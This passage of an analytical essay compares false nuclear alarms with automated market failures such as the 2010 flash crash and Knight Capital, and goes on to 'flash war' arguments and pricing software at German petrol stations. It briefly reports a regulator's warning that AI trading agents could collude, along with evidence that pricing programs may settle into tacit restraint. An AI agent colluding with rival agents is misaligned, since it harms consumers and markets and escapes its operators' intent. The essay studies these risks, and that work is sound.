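But the same events support the officials on a narrower point. In both November 1979 and June 1980, the error arose downstream of the sensors, and officers who could check the sensors found it within minutes. Sagan explains why false alarms would continue, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found in 1985 that they had not stopped. He does not show how often one would get past every independent check. The officials, however, were too confident. Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable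 action, which a few successes cannot establish.

An alarm on one side can also alarm the other. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defense official expressed only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

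Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident leads to war only if someone decides to attack because of it, and people make that decision when they believe that waiting would be disastrous. Preventing accidents is therefore only part of the remedy. Giving both sides forces that can survive a first strike also helps, because neither then has to act on doubtful evidence.

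Schelling distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Bombers that are always in the air may crash more often, but they do not have to rush when an alarm sounds. Brown described the reverse arrangement when he explained the SAC alerts twenty years later. Those bombers were on the ground and had to react to every warning. In the standoff game, survivable forces reduce both the gain from striking first and the loss from being struck, which raises the break-even error rate.

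Sagan is probably right that errors will keep getting through, and the officials are right that people stopped the known ones. Schelling's point helps to reconcile these views, because how long people keep stopping errors depends partly on how much time they have to be sceptical.

### What automation would remove

In an automated launch system, a fault in the program or its inputs could cause a launch directly, without a separate decision to launch. The clearest example is the alarm of 28 May 1980, which lasted six seconds. That was too short for anyone to respond, but a program could have acted on the alarm many times.

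Programs may sometimes handle alarms better than people do. A rule requiring the sensors to confirm NORAD's display would have immediately rejected the false attacks of November 1979 and June 1980. SAC's duty officers followed a human procedure that lacked such a rule, and they sent crews to their bombers twice in four days. Designers can automate cross-checks so that they don't depend on officers remembering them under stress.

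But cross-checks take time, and saving time is often the reason for automating. In 1983 Soviet satellites gave up to 30 minutes' warning and ground radars about 15. Even after a real launch, the radars would have detected nothing in the first minutes. A system that waited for them would lose about half of the warning time, so a state that feared losing its missiles would be tempted to let the system act on satellite data alone.

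Doubting an alarm is harder to automate. Petrov doubted his because it did not fit what he knew about how wars start, and the officers on duty in June 1980 noticed that the numbers on their screens did not look like a real attack. Programmers can include such knowledge if they think of it beforehand. They could have programmed a computer to ignore attacks of five missiles, but an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it, and the 1995 rocket incident shows why Russian planners might have refused to adopt it.

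People can also choose not to follow a procedure. In October 1979, officers hesitated even though they had a high-confidence radar report and a rule requiring them to call the most senior officials. If the missile had been real, that delay could have been disastrous. A program would have followed the rule whether or not the missile was real.

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022, and theirs also covers actions critical to informing those decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. States have found it harder to agree on anything more binding. In late 2025 several nuclear-armed states voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

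A promise to keep people in control of the launch decision would not have prevented any of the false alarms described here, because people were already in control each time. The machines' errors affected what those people saw. Keeping a person in the decision preserves the chance that someone will disbelieve a false alarm, but that person also needs independent information and enough time to use it.

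## Observation: crashes and price wars in automated markets

An officer who receives a nuclear alarm has a few minutes to doubt it, but trading programs respond to one another in thousandths of a second, so an error can pass through many of them before a person notices. Exchanges record every trade, so it is possible to trace an error from one program to the next. Most trading programs are not designed to deter anyone, so market crashes mainly show how far an error can spread. Software that sets petrol prices is a closer parallel to deterrence, because each station avoids undercutting its rivals only if it expects them to respond.

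### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this description from the joint report of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

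The program did what its users had told it to do, and their mistake was having it follow trading volume. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders, which bought and sold constantly but as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers as a group held at most 1,500. Together these intermediaries could absorb less than a tenth of the fund's order. When they reached their limits they sold, often to each other. According to the regulators' report, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, shortly before the fall ended, but added only about 200 to their holdings. A program that set its selling rate by trading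 volume could sell roughly 2,400 more contracts because of those trades.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *h* contracts of trading in total, including the first sale and all the resales. If other trading stays constant at *V*₀, total volume settles at

*V* = *V*₀ / (1 − 0.09*h*).

| Trades per contract sold (*h*) | Total volume, compared with no program |
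|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 10 times |
| 11.2 or more | Grows without limit |

The program's own sales grow in proportion. Its rule is harmless if buyers keep what they buy but unstable if each contract changes hands a dozen times, which testing the program alone could not have shown.

The E-mini price fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software then detected that the next trades would move the price too far and stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. Prices steadied almost at once, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started.

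CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single recovery cannot show what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The pause was far too short for most people to decide anything, but it worked because it stopped programs from reacting to one another's sales. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. In May 2010 the contracts were worth about as much after the fall as before it, whereas after a real shock traders would first have to work out the new value.

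The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded on other markets. Some traders had spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many ordinary investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped, and there were now almost no buyers for them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

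### Who caused the crash?

The regulators treated the fund's order as the trigger. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit", since bad news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

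In 2015 American prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders probably made the market more fragile that day, but he had switched the program off about five minutes before the pause, so they cannot directly explain the steepest part of the fall.

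Kirilenko and colleagues support the claim that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by behaving in ways that had caused no trouble in a normal market. The traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices dropped further. But the relationship between their trades and price changes was the same as on the three previous days, and their share of trading was lower, at 29% instead of 34%. Popular accounts often blame the traders more than this evidence supports. Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, for instance, calls their algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash.

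People who certify automated agents would have found no fault in the high-frequency programs, whose error rate may have been zero by any sensible definition.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Two years later, the American broker Knight Capital had a plain malfunction when it updated the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch for that function, which turned the function back on on that server.

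The old function split large orders into small ones and originally counted completed trades to determine when to stop. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

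Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight's engineers then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too.

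An error rate would have been a poor guide to this risk, because Knight's eighth server made no mistakes until the switch came on and then mishandled every order of the new type. The malfunction did most of its damage without any feedback from rivals. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, but other firms mostly took the other side of its bad trades. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss.

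An automatic limit on Knight's own orders would have stopped the malfunction within seconds, and Knight could have installed one without anyone else's agreement.

### When the pauses spread the trouble

American exchanges have been able to halt the whole stock market since the year after the 1987 crash, but they did so only once before 2020, in October 1997 (IEX, *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*). The falls of May 2010 were not large enough to trigger a halt, so regulators added circuit breakers for single stocks, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A more elaborate system, with a moving band of permitted prices for each stock, later replaced them.

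On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, this system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, by the SEC's count. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. When a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices back together. They cannot do this safely when some of the shares are not trading, because they cannot sell those shares or tell what they are worth. Some large funds briefly fell by over 20% while the shares they held fell much less. When a halted fund reopened at a poor price, it could soon hit the edge of its new band and stop again.

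Each halt followed a sensible rule for one security, but together the halts removed the information traders needed to correct the prices of the others. The five-second pause in 2010, by contrast, covered the whole E-mini market at once. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* similarly objects that an aggressive trigger can do harm when a quick reaction would have solved the problem. However, evidence from the London Stock Exchange suggests that halts help keep trouble from spreading to other stocks, even though they do little for the halted stock. The main problem in 2015 was a lack of coordination, and the exchanges later agreed on common rules for reopening.

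### Forced sales and an Indian auction

The clearest recent case comes from cryptocurrency markets, where many traders borrow to increase their bets. If a trader's collateral loses too much value, the exchange's program sells it without the trader's approval. These sales lower prices further, which can trigger forced sales of other borrowers' collateral. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods, these programs closed out more than $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

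Some of those borrowers had not really crossed the line. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to be worth one dollar fell to about 65 cents, though it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's program valued collateral at Binance's own price and sold off the positions of traders who held the token as collateral. This was a false alarm, because the program applied its rule correctly to a misleading price. Checking any other exchange would have revealed the error, much as checking the sensors revealed that NORAD's attacks were false. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. No authority could pause all the exchanges at once, and the wave of sales ended only when buyers returned and few vulnerable borrowers were left.

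After turmoil in the closing auction on India's National Stock Exchange in 2026, the exchange's chief, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed traders' algorithms. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports his view that traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. Chauhan was defending his own exchange's rules, so his diagnosis needs independent support. Programs trained under one set of rules could well misbehave under another, but that would be as much a reason to test new rules on the programs beforehand as to retrain the programs.

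Regulators expect newer trading agents to add to these problems. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that they could amplify volatility and might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, drew the best-known military lesson from these events. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned that automated forces could set off a "flash war", in which accidents escalate faster than people can respond. Regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such safeguard. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he repeated the argument and added that competition makes the danger hard to avoid, because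 a military may feel that it has to match the speed of a rival's machines even if they decide badly.

The cases above partly support this, since they show that programs can interact in ways their owners did not foresee and that most of the damage can come before anyone understands it. But a trader that loses money through someone else's error has no reason to retaliate, and instead sells or withdraws. A crash also tends to end by itself because a low enough price attracts buyers, whereas an attack does not become more attractive to its victim as it gets worse. And an exchange can cancel trades. A war between machines could therefore be much worse than a crash, but crashes are not evidence that machines would start a war, because retaliation plays no part in them.

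A crash resembles the standoff game because a trader that expects others to sell does better by selling first, just as a side that expects a strike does better by striking first. Borrowed money adds to the pressure, because a trader that waits may be forced to sell. A crash is therefore a reasonable model of two sides rushing to pre-empt each other, but a poor model of tit for tat.

Critics of the analogy also point out that decisions are often not the slowest part of a war. Eliminating a one-minute decision would save time equal to only about 3% of a land-based missile's 30-minute flight. A state whose forces can survive the attack can use the flight time to check its sensors. On this view, automation could even leave more time for thought by finding false alarms sooner.

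But not all weapons have to travel. Rodriguez, summarising the interview with Scharre, notes that physical war is bound by logistics while cyber operations already move at machine speed. Short-range weapons and lasers also act with little delay. A fast exchange in one of these areas could spread to slower ones. If two sides' programs attacked each other's networks and damaged one side's missile warning system, that side might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. The more damaging cyberattacks often depend on access that takes months to gain, but once the access exists, the attacks can happen in moments.

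Missile flight time sets the pace only if governments choose to use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how they might give that time up. A state that expects to lose a conventional war within hours, or fears for its nuclear forces, may decide to launch on warning or delegate the launch decision in advance. Horowitz expects states that trust their forces to survive a first strike to be more careful, and points out that militaries generally want weapons that work and dislike losing control of them. But wanting a system to work does not guarantee that it will, as Knight Capital's failure showed.

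### Has anyone tested the idea?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that nobody had tested claims about flash wars, and reports an attempt to do so. In early 2023 the think tank ran two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a nuclear-armed state whose rival threatened its ally and then attacked. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, and the other did not. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player relied on military responses alone.

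This is weak evidence against flash wars. If the groups were equal in size and each player counts as one observation, the game could reliably have detected only a very large difference, such as 25% of one group choosing an option and 75% of the other. More importantly, people made all the decisions, and the organisers had fixed the rival's moves in advance. The game tested whether information about a rival's AI would alarm experienced officials. It included no programs that respond to each other, which is what would cause a flash war.

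CSIS also argues that a program trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This is a fair use of base rates, but a program could strike first even if it predicts that war is unlikely. In the standoff game, an 11.1% chance of attack is enough to trigger a first strike.

The players saw a more realistic danger. They wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but worried that the rival's automated warning system might not distinguish this from preparation for an attack.

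### Circuit breakers for rivals

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the circuit breaker. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the kinds of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to include a breaker. If the measure rose too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, while surveillance continued. Continuing surveillance is sensible because in August 2015 the trading halts left traders unable to tell what assets were worth.

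The proposal's main weakness, which the Center acknowledges, is that war has no equivalent of a central exchange. The five-second pause in 2010 held because every E-mini order went through one computer, so no trader had to trust another to stop. Two rival states would each have to rely on the other's circuit breaker.

In the standoff game, a side gains by pausing only if it is at least 88.9% sure that its rival will also pause, which is the same condition as for holding. A circuit breaker that each side controls for itself therefore leaves the dilemma unresolved, and it operates when trust is lowest. An aggressor could also stay just below the level that triggers the breaker, or strike hard and then use the pause to protect its gains. The Center suggests allowing proportionate defence during a pause, but both sides may describe their actions as defence.

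Inspectors could help if they could confirm that the circuit breakers worked. The Center cites the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but that body inspects factories and stockpiles, which are much harder to change than software after the inspectors leave.

Horowitz proposes a more modest measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would give states a forum for sharing information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning. Although the forum could not stop an exchange that lasts seconds, it could make it easier afterwards for a state to explain that an attack was a malfunction and for its rival to believe this. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated conflict, that kind of shared knowledge keeps one misreading from turning into a lasting fight.

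States can also limit their own agents without a treaty. A military could cap how many offensive actions an agent may take before a person renews its authority, which is the control that Knight lacked. The cap would limit the damage from a malfunction even if the rival has no cap. It would also weaken the response to a real attack, so it suits forces that can survive a first strike and wait to respond. Governments will find it much harder to accept where the first few seconds decide the outcome, as they may in some cyber operations.

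### Petrol stations that watch each other

In a price war, unlike in a crash, firms retaliate against each other. Two petrol stations on the same road both earn more if neither undercuts the other, and each has a reason to keep its price up if it expects the other to match any cut.

Faster responses strengthen this kind of deterrence. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour and earn 8 cents a litre. One cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers until the other matches it, after which both earn 7 cents a litre for the rest of the day. Compared with its earnings before the cut, the first station gains €60 an hour until it is matched and loses €10 an hour afterwards. Over 24 hours, the cut pays only if the rival takes more than about 3.4 hours to respond. It may well be worthwhile against a manager who checks prices twice a day, but it loses over €200 against a program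 that responds in five minutes.

Fast retaliation makes restraint more stable in these markets because undercutting a rival's price does not damage its ability to respond. By contrast, in the arms race in speed that worries Scharre, each side fears losing its forces before it can use them. Whether faster agents help or harm deterrence depends a good deal on what a first strike can destroy.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for such effects among German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). German law requires stations to report every price change within minutes, so the economists had a detailed record of prices across the country. Pricing software became widely available there around 2017, but no public list showed which stations used it, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more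 frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

Stations may adopt software because their market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand, assuming that head offices influence the choice for reasons unrelated to any one local market.

| Type of station | Change in profit margin after adoption |
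|---|---|
| No local competitor | None |
| At least one local competitor | Up 9% on average |
| Two-station market, one adopts | None |
| Two-station market, both adopt | Up 28% |

Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, as they should have if the software had only helped stations cut waste or predict demand. The difference between markets with one adopter and those with two is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the gain comes from how the programs respond to each other. In the two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay may mean that the programs, or the people adjusting them, slowly learned that price cuts are unprofitable.

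The German margins are good, though not conclusive, evidence that automated agents can reach restraint outside a simulation. The economists could not see the software or confirm who had it, and wrong guesses about adoption would make the results less clear. High margins also do not prove deterrence without a forced price cut like the one in the simulated pricing experiments. The margins would look the same if the programs had merely stopped trying low prices, as some simulated traders did after unlucky losses.

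The study provides even less information about errors. Average margins do not show whether a rival matches a mistaken price cut for an hour or for a month, or which program raises its price first. The price records could answer some of these questions. A station that charged 15 cents instead of €1.50 for ten minutes almost certainly made a mistake, and the timestamps would show how its neighbours responded and how long their prices took to recover. The German stations have an easier task than the cartel in Green and Porter's theory, whose members could not see one another's output. The stations can look up a rival's exact price, so false alarms should be rare and malfunctions easy to see.
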